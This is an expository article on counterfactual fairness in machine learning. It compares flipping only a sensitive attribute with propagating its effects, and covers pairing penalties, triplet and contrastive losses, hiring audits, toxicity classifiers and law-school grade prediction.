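# Counterfactual fairness and training pairs made by flipping a sensitive attribute

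## What counterfactual fairness asks and how models learn from pairs

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging predictions and decisions about individual people. For example, a university might use a statistical model to forecast how well applicants will do, and turn down a woman who gets a low forecast. The forecast was counterfactually fair to her with respect to sex if she would have received the same one had she been a man.

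Lawyers had this idea before computer scientists put it into a formula. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, quote a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court on employment discrimination. The court's central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". That last clause has two possible readings. Sex may have affected which courses an applicant took at school and what score she got on a test. Keeping everything else the same could mean leaving her file as it is, or leaving her underlying abilities as they are and letting the file change as it would have if her sex had been different. Nabi and Shpitser take the court to mean the first reading. Counterfactual fairness rests on the second, and much of the dispute over training data stems from the choice between them.

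### The definition and the three steps

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the standard its name. They write A for the sensitive attribute (a trait such as race or sex on which the decision should not depend), X for the rest of the person's record, Y for the outcome to predict and Ŷ for the prediction. U stands for the background factors, meaning the unobserved traits of a person that the sensitive attribute does not cause. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record (x, a), every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

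P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

For a person whose record shows x and a, the chance that the model predicts y must be the same whether the attribute stays at a or is set to a′. The terms to the right of the vertical bar are identical on both sides of the equation because both sides describe the same person, using what we know about her from the actual world. The only difference is the subscript, which changes from A←a to A←a′.

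The formula has meaning only once someone specifies how the attribute affects the rest of the record, which a structural causal model does. The model consists of background factors, observed variables, and one equation for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and background factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value.

Intervening differs from looking up cases in a dataset. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Suppose the season determines how long the sprinkler runs, and you want to know how slippery it makes the pavement. If you select the days on which it ran for ten minutes, your sample will over-represent certain seasons and their rainfall. If you switch it on for ten minutes yourself, the season no longer affects how long it runs. A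 counterfactual goes further than either, because it concerns a case that has already happened and has to take into account what happened in it.

A small example will serve from here on. Let A be 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Let X be a standardised test score that obeys the equation X = A + U, where U is standard normal, that is, spread in a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Men in this invented world score one point higher than women with the same background factors, perhaps because their schools coached them for the test. Our applicant has A = 0 and X = 0.5. To find out what her record would have been had she been a man takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

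1. Infer the background factors from the record. Since 0.5 = 0 + U, her U is 0.5.
2. Set the attribute to its new value, A = 1.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. Her score becomes X = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The result, (A = 1, X = 1.5), is her propagated counterfactual, in which the attribute and everything it causes have changed but the background factors have not. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses the same construction for a woman who applies for a loan and calls the result her "S-twin". The direct flip changes only the recorded attribute, which gives (A = 1, X = 0.5).

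The direct flip produces a different person from the man our applicant would have been, even though it looks like the more faithful copy because it differs from the original in only one place. Under the equation X = A + U, a man with a score of 0.5 has U = −0.5, which is a full standard deviation below our applicant on the background factors. Kusner and colleagues use the same equation to point out that two people with the same score but different attributes must also differ in U, so comparing them means comparing different individuals.

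The same model can be judged fair with one choice of copy and unfair with another. For example, one rule might score applicants using the test score as it stands, while another might first subtract the attribute from that score.

| Scoring rule | Applicant (A = 0, X = 0.5) | Direct flip (A = 1, X = 0.5) | Propagated counterfactual (A = 1, X = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| X − A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

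Under the direct flip, the first rule is fair and the second penalises men. Under the propagated counterfactual, the first rule gives our applicant one point less than she would have had as a man, and the second gives her the same score either way. The 2017 definition uses the propagated counterfactual.

In this example the equation determines U exactly, but usually it will not. If a score depends on both ability and luck on the day, many combinations of the two could produce the same record. The first step then yields a probability distribution over U instead of a single number, which is why the definition compares probabilities.

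Researchers use both kinds of copy, sometimes in the same study. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) build two sets of pairs for each dataset. They flip only the attribute in one set, and in the other they also have a language model rewrite the features it identifies as affected by the attribute. For network data, *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) lists another option, searching the data for a similar example that already has the other attribute. Researchers can then test a model by counting how often its decision differs within a pair. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two such measures: the share of rejected people whose counterfactual versions the model accepts, and the share of accepted people whose counterfactual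 versions it rejects.

### Why hiding the attribute is not enough

Removing sex or race from a model's inputs, known as blindness or fairness through unawareness, fails to prevent discrimination when another feature is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about the removed attribute. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and are more likely to prefer red cars. People of a certain race are also more likely to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anybody else and have no more accidents. The insurer cannot observe aggression, so it sets prices by the colour of the car, and people of that race pay more on average even though their risk is no higher.

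Let A be race, coded as group 0 or 1, U be aggression, X the preference for red cars on a continuous scale, and Y the accident rate, with X = αA + βU and Y = γU. Set all three coefficients to 1 and put half the drivers in each group, so that X = A + U as before and Y = U. The best straight-line prediction from X alone is then 0.8X − 0.4. Suppose a driver's aggression is 0.5, so his true accident rate is 0.5 whichever group he belongs to. His X is 0.5 if he is in group 0 and 1.5 if he is in group 1, so the insurer predicts a rate of 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The insurer would therefore charge the same driver more if he were in group 1, even though it never sees anyone's race.

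The insurer can fix this prediction by including race, the column it was trying not to use. A regression on both X and A gives X − A, which equals U, so the driver's prediction is 0.5 whichever group he belongs to. The model needs his race to determine how much of his preference for red cars is related to his driving.

Adding the attribute does not always help. Besides the red car example, Kusner and colleagues give one about policing, in which race affects where people live and heavily policed neighbourhoods have more arrests. In this example, the recorded outcome itself depends on X, so a regression on X and A reproduces that dependence and carries the effect of race into the prediction.

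A more general approach is to predict only from variables that the attribute A does not cause. If W is such a variable, setting A to a new value changes none of the equations that produce W, so W's distribution stays the same. The distribution of a prediction made from W alone then stays the same too, as the definition requires.

The insurer's second formula is an example of this, since X − A mentions the attribute but equals U. In practice, race and sex may affect nearly everything in a file, as Kusner and colleagues assumed in their experiment on law school grades. That leaves U, which nobody has measured. Using it requires trusting the equations that recover it, and some critics doubt that such equations make sense for race or sex at all.

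Two other fairness criteria will come up often. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, or P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). Individual fairness requires similar predictions for people who are similar under some agreed measure.

Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, class demographic parity as a criterion about associations in the data and counterfactual fairness as one about causes, which applies to each person individually. In university admissions, demographic parity means that women and men are admitted at equal rates. Counterfactual fairness, in the example given by *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), means that each woman has the chance of admission she would have had as a man, and each man the chance he would have had as a woman. Kusner and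 colleagues point out that a rule that discriminates strongly against half the people and strongly in favour of the other half may show no effect of the attribute on average.

The definition of counterfactual fairness does not require predictions to be accurate. A university that gives every applicant the same forecast satisfies it. A training method based on counterfactual fairness therefore needs a second component that keeps the model from meeting the definition with useless predictions.

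### The pairing penalty

A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a loss, which is a measure of how wrong its outputs are. The simplest way to use a pair is to keep the loss unchanged and add the second version to the training data with the same label as the first. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) compares this method, called counterfactual augmentation, with blindness and with a pairing penalty for detecting toxic comments on the internet. An ordinary classifier gave the sentence "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The researchers make the second version of a comment by swapping one identity word for another, which is a direct flip on text.

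Blindness here means replacing every identity word with one generic marker. The two sentences above then become the same input and must get the same answer. But proxies remain in text, as they do in insurance. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where the last word still reveals the religion when the first is hidden.

The pairing penalty leaves the words in and charges the model for reacting to them:

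total loss = ordinary loss + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x is the original, x′ the flipped version, and g the model's raw score before it becomes a probability (the logit). The researcher chooses the weight λ, which sets how heavily a difference is penalized. A probability of 98% corresponds to a logit of about 3.9 and a probability of 2% to about −3.9, so the penalty for the pair of sentences above would be about 7.8 times λ. Training also includes the ordinary loss. A model that gave every comment the same score would have no penalty, but its ordinary loss would be higher than that of a model that could separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

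With the same loss and architecture, the penalty can lead to different rules depending on how the counterfactual copy is made. In the applicant example, suppose the model's score is bX + cA, where b and c are learned. The direct flip raises A by 1 and leaves X alone, so the score changes by c. The penalty is zero when c = 0, which leaves bX, the blind rule that overcharged the driver of the red car. The propagated counterfactual raises both A and X by 1, so the score changes by b + c. The penalty is then zero when c = −b, which leaves b(X − A), a rule that depends on U alone and avoids the overcharge.

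The penalty can also apply further inside the model. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (Dong and Quan, 2026) applies it to a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each feature's representation draws on the others. Training compares the weights for the original record with those for a version with the sensitive category swapped, and penalises the difference. According to Anderson and colleagues, Dong and Quan acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee about the causal relation between the attribute and the prediction.

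### Embeddings and the triplet loss

The remaining two losses work on embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an example, and can be thought of as the example's position in a space. The standard illustration is from face recognition. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a network to turn a photograph of a face into 128 numbers, so that photographs of the same person are close together and photographs of different people are far apart. A face can then be recognised by measuring the distance between its embedding and those of known faces.

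They trained it on triplets. Each triplet has an anchor (some photograph), a positive (another photograph of the same person) and a negative (a photograph of somebody else). With d for the squared distance between two embeddings, the loss is

max(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin, 0).

The margin is how much farther from the anchor the negative must be than the positive for the loss to reach zero. Schroff and colleagues set it to 0.2, in a space where squared distances run from 0 to 4. If the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5 and the negative at 0.6, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training moves the positive closer to the anchor and the negative farther away. If the negative were at 0.7 instead, the loss would be zero and the triplet would no longer change the model. Most triplets drawn at random soon reach zero loss, so Schroff and colleagues chose ones that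 still violated the margin.

For fairness, the natural choice is to use the flipped copy as the positive. Martzloff, Posocco and Ferré (2023) do this with tabular data in *A Fair Classifier Embracing Triplet Collapse*. The anchor is a person's record, and the positive is a copy with only the sensitive feature changed. For the negative, they try either a random record with the opposite outcome, such as a high income when the anchor's is low, or any other record. The second option is riskier because the loss then doesn't use the outcome, so training doesn't specifically encourage the embedding to preserve it.

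When the positive is made by flipping only the sensitive attribute, its embedding may be very close to the anchor's before training begins. The term d(anchor, positive) is then close to zero, which affects both the gradients and the risk that the embeddings collapse into a few points. In face recognition, the positive is a new photograph with different light and a different pose, so the model has to learn the resemblance.

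### The contrastive loss

A triplet has one negative. The contrastive loss uses many at once, and it resembles a line-up: given the anchor, pick out its partner from a crowd. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, take a batch of N images and make two altered versions of each by random cropping, recolouring and blurring. For any one version, its sibling is the positive and the other 2(N − 1) pictures in the batch are negatives. The loss for one anchor is

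−log [ exp(s(anchor, positive)/τ) / Σ exp(s(anchor, other)/τ) ],

where s is the similarity of two embeddings (the cosine of the angle between them), the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is in effect the probability of choosing the right partner. With their largest batch, of 8,192 images, each anchor had 16,382 negatives. A model that found all of them equally similar to the anchor would have a loss of about 9.7, and it could bring that down only by moving the positive closer than the crowd.

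In this loss, the flipped example serves as the positive. If a batch holds N people and their N flipped copies, each person's positive is their own copy, and their negatives are all the other people and those people's copies. When labels are available, they can be used to choose positives and negatives more selectively. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervised form in which positives share the anchor's label and negatives come from other classes. It makes no flipped copies and forms its pairs from real records.

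*DualFair* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2023) addresses counterfactual fairness by treating each person and a counterfactual version of that person as a positive pair. To address demographic parity, it draws all the negatives from the person's own group, so women serve as negatives for women and men for men. Pushing members of the same group apart spreads the group out, and the method steers every group towards the same bell-shaped distribution. If this succeeds, a person's group can no longer be inferred from their position in the space.

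To see what the positive pairs contributed, Han and colleagues retrained the model without the term that draws the two versions together. On a standard census dataset for predicting income, including the term modestly reduced the average gap between the predictions for a person and for the counterfactual version, from 0.08 to 0.06. The only pair they print shows a larger improvement, with probabilities of 0.24 and 0.45 when the term is left out and 0.22 and 0.24 when it is included. In that pair, the recorded age and family relationship change along with gender, because Han and colleagues produce their counterfactuals with a network that infers background factors and rebuilds the whole record. In the triplets that Martzloff and colleagues use, the positive differs from the anchor only in the sensitive column.

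## The case for changing only the sensitive attribute

The direct flip is practical because researchers can make one without first settling how race or sex affects the rest of a person's file. They change one entry and leave the others alone, so anyone can check what changed, and two researchers who start from the same record will produce the same copy. A propagated counterfactual is only as good as the equations used to produce it. Dong and Quan object in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* that those equations often require strong assumptions that are difficult to validate in practice.

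A direct flip can also be made for any record that states the attribute, whereas other methods may not produce a usable pair for every record. Anderson and colleagues had a language model rewrite medical and criminal records as they would have been if the person's race were different. They discarded 127 of 398 pairs from one dataset and 843 of 3,696 from the other because the rewritten records violated causal relations they had estimated from the data. They did not have to filter their direct flips this way.

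The direct flip tests only whether a decision responds to the attribute itself. The court asked the same question in 1996, if we read it as leaving the rest of the applicant's file unchanged. Social scientists have tested employers on this question for decades.

### The hiring audit

Early hiring audits in the United States sent pairs of trained people, one white and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. The researchers matched each pair on height, weight, dialect and hairstyle. Critics replied that coaching could not remove every difference between two people, and that the applicants knew the study's purpose and could adjust their behavior to it.

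For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, randomly assigning each a name such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A white name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. The same résumé carried a white name at some employers and a Black name at others, so only the name could explain the gap.

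*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, reports a much larger audit. They sent about 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. Within 30 days, the employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Kline and colleagues point out that an employer who lets perceived race influence whom to contact is treating applicants differently on a ground American law forbids, whatever the motive.

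Kline and colleagues drew schools, work histories and ages at random and independently of the name, so the Black and white applications were alike only on average. An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would probably notice. But a tester can submit the same file to a computer model twice with a single entry changed, and measure the difference for that applicant instead of an average over thousands.

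Opposite biases can cancel out in an average. Kline and colleagues found no significant overall gap between men and women, but the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. A flip test that measures the size of each difference, regardless of direction, avoids this cancellation.

Changing even one word in these audits may also signal more than the researcher intended, since a name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested for this using the education of mothers who had given their babies the names in the study, and found little relation between the mothers' education and the callback rate.

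### Flips in tables and graphs

Flipping a sensitive attribute in a table changes only that attribute's column. Dong and Quan describe a dataset of 40 men and 60 women, to which the flip adds 40 "women" and 60 "men" who match the originals in every other column. If the attribute has nine categories, as age does in one of their datasets, each record has eight flipped versions. They define counterfactual fairness as equal predictions for any two policyholders who differ only in the sensitive attribute. They cite Kusner and colleagues for this definition, although the 2017 formula allows the rest of the record to change too.

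Anderson and colleagues used flips of race to correct a transformer that others had trained. They recorded how the flip changed the activations in one layer, then shifted those activations the opposite way during each prediction. A correction learned from records of children with a possible urinary tract infection reduced the average gap between the two members of a pair by 0.154 on those records and by 0.089 on records of criminal defendants in Florida. Accuracy fell by 5.5 and 4.3 percentage points, respectively. Corrections learned from the language model's rewritten records reduced the gap by only 0.018 to 0.088, but lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

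A correction learned from flips of the defendants' records did worse, widening the gap on those records by 0.165 at the same strength. Anderson and colleagues suspect the cause is features that correlate strongly with race and that the flip left unchanged. More generally, they suggest that a bare flip can create an unrealistic record, so that part of the correction reflects the record's oddness rather than race. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two kinds of pairs also differed in number and in how the researchers filtered them.

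Graphs add a complication because a prediction about one person also depends on data about other people. In a graph neural network, each person is a node, links connect similar people, and the model builds each node's embedding from the features of that node and its neighbours. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) presents NIFTY, a training method that flips a node's recorded sensitive attribute and keeps everything else constant, including its links. NIFTY penalises the distance between the embeddings of the original and altered nodes. During training, it also adds random noise to other features and drops some links to make the embeddings stable under small accidental changes too.

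The simplicity of the flip allows a piece of mathematics that a propagated counterfactual would not. When the attribute is coded 0 or 1, flipping it changes the input by exactly 1. If u is the node, ũ its flipped version and ENC the network that computes embeddings, then

‖ENC(ũ) − ENC(u)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

Here W_k is the weight matrix that layer k applies to the node's own features, and ‖W_k‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. Flipping the sensitive attribute creates an initial difference of 1, and each layer multiplies the difference by at most ‖W_k‖. NIFTY therefore rescales the weights in each layer to limit how far a flip can move the embedding. A propagated counterfactual may change many entries by unknown amounts, so its initial difference has no fixed size.

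To measure the effect, Agarwal and colleagues calculate the share of test nodes whose predicted label changes when they flip the attribute. In a graph of 1,000 clients of a German bank, flipping sex changed the credit rating that a standard network gave to 21.4% of clients. With NIFTY, the share was 1.1%. In a graph of 18,876 American defendants, flipping race changed 9.0% of predictions with the standard network and 0.8% with NIFTY.

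Agarwal and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that these gains do not sacrifice predictive performance. They tested five networks on three graphs, and the AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one) fell in 12 of the 15 comparisons. For the standard network on the defendants' graph, it fell from 86.5% to 81.4%.

### Swapping words in text

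The case for changing only the sensitive attribute is strongest for text. Anyone who changes a person's race in a table has to ask what else in that person's life would have been different. That question doesn't arise when replacing the word "gay" in an internet comment, because the comment is all there is to classify. In defence of their method, Garg and colleagues argue that they intervene on words rather than on anybody's identity, so their interventions are well defined even if interventions on race are not.

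Researchers set out to correct a toxicity classifier that scored "Some people are gay" at 98% and "Some people are straight" at 2%. It scored "Some people are Muslim" at 46%, "Some people are Jewish" at 28% and "Some people are Christian" at 4%. Earlier research had traced such scores to the training data, where words like "gay" appeared relatively often in comments that human raters labelled toxic.

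Garg and colleagues call their standard counterfactual token fairness. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model reads as one unit. The researcher starts with a list of identity words and, for any two of them, replaces every occurrence of one in a comment with the other. The classifier meets the standard if these swaps never change its prediction by more than a small chosen amount. The counterfactual token fairness gap is the average change in the predicted probability. A comment that contains no word on the list has no swapped version, so it does not count.

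To reduce the gap they compared blindness, augmentation and the pairing penalty, which they call counterfactual logit pairing. Over the whole training set, pairing minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E |g(x) − g(x′)|.

The sums run over the comments x in the training data. J is the ordinary loss, which compares the predicted probability f(x) with the label y. As before, g is the score before it becomes a probability, and λ is the weight of the penalty. E is the average over all swapped versions x′ of the comment. Computing that average would be slow, so training used one randomly chosen swapped version of each comment.

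The training data came from 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Of 50 identity terms, Garg and colleagues used 35 in training and held out 12 to test whether fairness would extend to words the methods had not treated. They used the other three, all two-word phrases, only for evaluation. They trained every model ten times and averaged the results. They measured fairness on comments from a different forum, where identity words were more common, and kept only comments of ten tokens or fewer because a swap in a short comment is more likely to make sense. They also used an existing set of artificial sentences built from templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE", in which the identity word should make no difference.

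The table gives the gaps for non-toxic comments and sentences. Smaller is better.

| Method | Forum comments, training words | Forum comments, held-out words | Template sentences, training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.226 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.082 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.015 |
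| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Augmentation helped little, and it made results on the template sentences worse. A likely reason is that it only adds labelled comments and trains the model with the ordinary loss, which doesn't compare the scores of the two versions. After augmentation, "Some people are gay" still scored 82% and "Some people are straight" 11%.

Blindness gives both sentences the same score by construction, but that score can be wrong. The blind model gave both sentences 61%, so it classed both as toxic. Its generic marker had picked up the association between some of the identity words and toxic text in the training data, and scored 54% on its own. With the pairing penalty at λ = 5, both sentences scored 14%, and a single identity word scored 12% on average.

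Pairing worked much less well on held-out words, where the best result was a fall from 0.091 to 0.076, about a sixth, compared with nearly 99% on the words used in training. Garg and colleagues correctly present pairing as the method that generalises best, but most of its benefit was limited to the training words. They found that it worked so well on those words because the penalty had nearly merged their embeddings into one. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of identity words was 0.25 without correction and 0.87 with pairing.

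Overall performance was nearly the same for every method, with an AUROC between 0.962 and 0.964 on the Wikipedia test comments, but most of those comments mention no identity group. Among those that do, the methods that reduced the gap got better at recognising harmless comments and worse at catching toxic ones. With λ = 5, the model missed 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the classifier had missed. In 27 of the 83, the identity word arguably contributed to the toxicity. The rate of catching toxic comments also became less even across identity words, with the average difference rising from 0.082 to 0.112, while the corresponding difference for harmless comments fell from 0.084 to 0.041.

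Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their swaps are narrow. The counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", but swapping only the listed word produces "Jews go to church". The same problem arises whenever a comment refers to a group in several ways. Identity words can also have other meanings, so a program that replaces "black" with "Asian" will turn "black coffee" into "Asian coffee". Garg and colleagues suggest using a model that rewrites the whole sentence. The pairing formula would work unchanged with such copies, since it doesn't depend on how x′ was produced, but the method would lose the simplicity that made the flip appealing.

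### Longer lists, a public tool and attention

If fairness hardly extends beyond the listed words, one remedy is to add more words. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, did this automatically at LinkedIn. They started with ten pairs such as "man" and "woman", found the ten words with the most similar embeddings to each word in a pair, and formed every combination of the two sets. They kept a combination if the 500 nearest neighbours of its two words overlapped enough, which indicates that people use the words in similar contexts. Their training penalised the model for treating a comment differently from its swapped or blinded version.

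They measured all models with the long list. On a dataset of toxic comments, the gap was 0.0084 without correction, 0.0057 after pairing with the ten original pairs, and 0.0008 after pairing with the long list. On a hate speech dataset, the corresponding gaps were 0.067, 0.047 and 0.012. Because the test used the long list, the model trained with that list was tested on words it had already seen, and its results don't show how it would treat other words. It also missed more toxic comments, as its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 73%.

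A mechanical procedure can produce pairs that aren't strict flips. Wadhwa and colleagues' list of possible pairs includes "boy" with "person" and "guy" with "wife". Swapping "guy" for "wife" changes marital status as well as sex.

Google built the method into a library for TensorFlow, its machine-learning software. TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation* illustrates the need for it with Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity and at one time scored "I am a lesbian" at 0.51 and "I am a man" at 0.2. A developer first makes copies of the training data with the sensitive terms removed or replaced, then measures how often the model's decision changes. If it changes too often, the developer retrains the model with the pairing penalty and measures again.

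TensorFlow's *Using Counterfactual Logit Pairing* defines a flip as a change in the decision when the sensitive attribute in an example changes. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of examples. Agarwal and colleagues use the same measure for graphs and call it the unfairness score. It is easy to explain and counts what matters to the person who gets the decision, but it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the two Perspective sentences count as a flip because their scores, 0.51 and 0.2, fall on different sides. The scores for "Some people are Muslim" (46%) and "Some people are Christian" (4%) are further apart but don't count as a flip, because both are below the threshold. For models whose scores people use directly, TensorFlow recommends a continuous measure, such as the gap between the scores.

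TensorFlow's documentation also advises against using the tool where the identity term legitimately bears on the answer, and states that the method is not intended for predictions about individuals, for example by manipulating a person's identity. These restrictions fit Garg and colleagues' defence of word swaps, but they exclude flipping the sensitive attribute in tables of borrowers, patients and defendants, as others have since done.

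Dong and Quan are among those who applied this approach to tabular data. They first tried penalising differences between predictions, as Garg and colleagues had done. This enforced fairness but substantially damaged performance, because the penalty constrained the whole network. Forcing the attention weights for different groups to their average also failed. They settled on a milder attention penalty, applied only to the weights that connect the sensitive feature with the others. They also removed the connections through which information could bypass the attention step, so that a model with equal attention would give equal predictions.

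One experiment used a million synthetic bank applications modelled on real fraud data, with age as the sensitive attribute. The average difference between predictions for a record and its flipped versions fell from 0.073 to 0.000 in the test data, while the AUROC fell only from 0.893 to 0.891. In an ordinary transformer, the same penalty reduced the difference only from 0.080 to 0.065, which supports the view that the network's design matters as much as the penalty. The difference also fell to zero in an experiment on 235,636 business insurance policies, with the firm's credit score as the sensitive attribute.

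A model that never saw the sensitive column would also score zero on this measure, so a zero is less impressive than it looks. Dong and Quan reject deleting the column because other features can stand in for it. Mortgage payments, credit limits and the age of a credit account together reveal much of what a credit score does. The direct flip leaves these features unchanged, so a model could rely on them heavily without affecting the measured difference. In the insurance data, the difference under the flip fell to zero, while the difference between predictions for the credit-score groups fell by about half, from 114 to 59.

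## The case for also changing what the attribute affects

Flipping only the sensitive attribute leaves its proxies unchanged. If sex or race has shaped the rest of a person's record, changing that one entry does not show what the record would look like if the person belonged to the other group. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, treats this as a critical flaw, since many features correlate with the protected attribute for historical and structural reasons. Suppose a woman applying for a loan has a five-year gap in employment, which she spent at home with her children. Flipping her sex produces a man with the same gap, although as a man she might never have stopped working. A model that rejects both because of the gap passes the flip test but still penalises her for a consequence of her sex.

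Critics of the direct flip therefore prefer propagated counterfactuals, which require a model of what the attribute affects and by how much. Some write the model's equations themselves, and others train a neural network to learn them from data.

### Predicting grades in law school

Kusner and colleagues tried the first approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. Each record contains the student's race, sex, earlier grade average, entrance exam score and average grade in the first year of law school. The task was to predict the first-year grade, as a school might when choosing applicants, without letting race or sex influence the prediction. They describe three levels of assumption that a researcher could make:

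- Level 1 uses only recorded features that the attribute does not affect. The researcher has to know which features those are, but needs no equations. Here it left nothing to work with, because Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex had biased both the earlier grades and the exam scores.
- Level 2 adds an unobserved background factor. Kusner and colleagues assumed that each student has some amount of "knowledge", independent of race and sex, and that earlier grades, exam score and first-year grade each depend on knowledge, race, sex and chance. They fitted these equations to the data, inferred a probability distribution over each student's knowledge, and predicted from that alone.
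- Level 3 assumes that each score is the sum of a part due to race and sex and a remainder. Kusner and colleagues used race and sex to predict each score, subtracted the prediction, and forecast the first-year grade from what was left.

Level 3 makes propagated counterfactuals easy to compute. The earlier grade average, for example, follows the equation

grades = b + w₁ × race + w₂ × sex + remainder.

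Changing a student's race adds or subtracts w₁ and leaves the remainder unchanged. Because race and sex are the regression's only inputs, w₁ is the average gap between the racial groups among students of the same sex. The model therefore treats the whole gap as an effect of race and shifts every student in a group by the same amount.

The typical error of a prediction (the root mean squared error) was 0.873 for a model that used every feature including race and sex, 0.894 for a blind model, 0.929 for the Level 2 predictor and 0.918 for the Level 3 predictor. These differences matter because even a model that uses every feature improves only modestly on giving every student the same forecast. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Zhang and Guo, 2023) made this comparison for 20,412 of these students, treating only race as sensitive. Giving every student the same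 forecast had an error of 0.952, and using every feature reduced it to 0.896. The fair predictor, which used inferred knowledge, reduced it to 0.932, a little over a third of that improvement.

People can disagree about how much that loss should worry a law school. In Kusner and colleagues' equations, race and sex also affect first-year grades. A predictor that matches those grades more closely may do so partly by reproducing the effect of race on them.

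Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the two ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair. They assumed the Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate students, first with their observed race and sex and then with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, but the blind model's shifted less than the full model's. Changing sex hardly affected them, because sex had little influence on the scores in the fitted equations.

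This test shows only how the ordinary predictors would behave if the Level 2 model were correct. The blind predictor would pass in a model where race had no effect on grades or exam scores. Kusner and colleagues say researchers should treat causal models as provisional, and how well they can be checked is a separate problem.

### Giving the model both versions

Predicting from the background factors alone means discarding the scores themselves. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, found a way to keep using them. For the applicant with A = 0 and X = 0.5, in the world where X = A + U, their method works as follows:

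1. Infer her background factors (U = 0.5) and generate her propagated counterfactual, which has a score of 1.5.
2. Combine the real and generated features with a symmetric function, meaning one whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs. The average is the simplest, and here it is (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.0.
3. Give the model this average together with U, and withhold the attribute and the original score.

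The man she would have been has a recorded score of 1.5. His U is also 0.5 and his generated counterpart has a score of 0.5, so the average is again 1.0. The model receives the same input whichever version is real, so it must return the same output whatever its weights. A pairing penalty discourages differences between the two versions but still allows them. Averaging the two scores removes the need for a penalty in training, but anyone who uses the model must generate a counterfactual for each new applicant.

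The guarantee holds only if the equation is right. Suppose being a man really adds half a point to the score, so that X = 0.5A + U, but the researcher still believes X = A + U. The applicant's input is still 1.0. As a man, she would have scored 1.0. The researcher would then infer that U = 0 and that the female counterpart would score 0, so the man's input would be the average of the two scores, 0.5. The woman's input is therefore half a point higher than the man's. With raw scores, the man's would have been half a point higher.

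The average also adds no information to U whenever the equations determine every version of the record from U. In this example, it always equals U + 0.5. Averaging can still help a simple predictor that cannot work out the useful quantity from U by itself. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, compared the two approaches using linear predictors. On the law school data, for which they fitted linear equations, the mean squared error was 0.829 with U alone and 0.827 with averaged features. On artificial data with nonlinear equations, it was 1.112 with U alone and 0.832 with averaged features.

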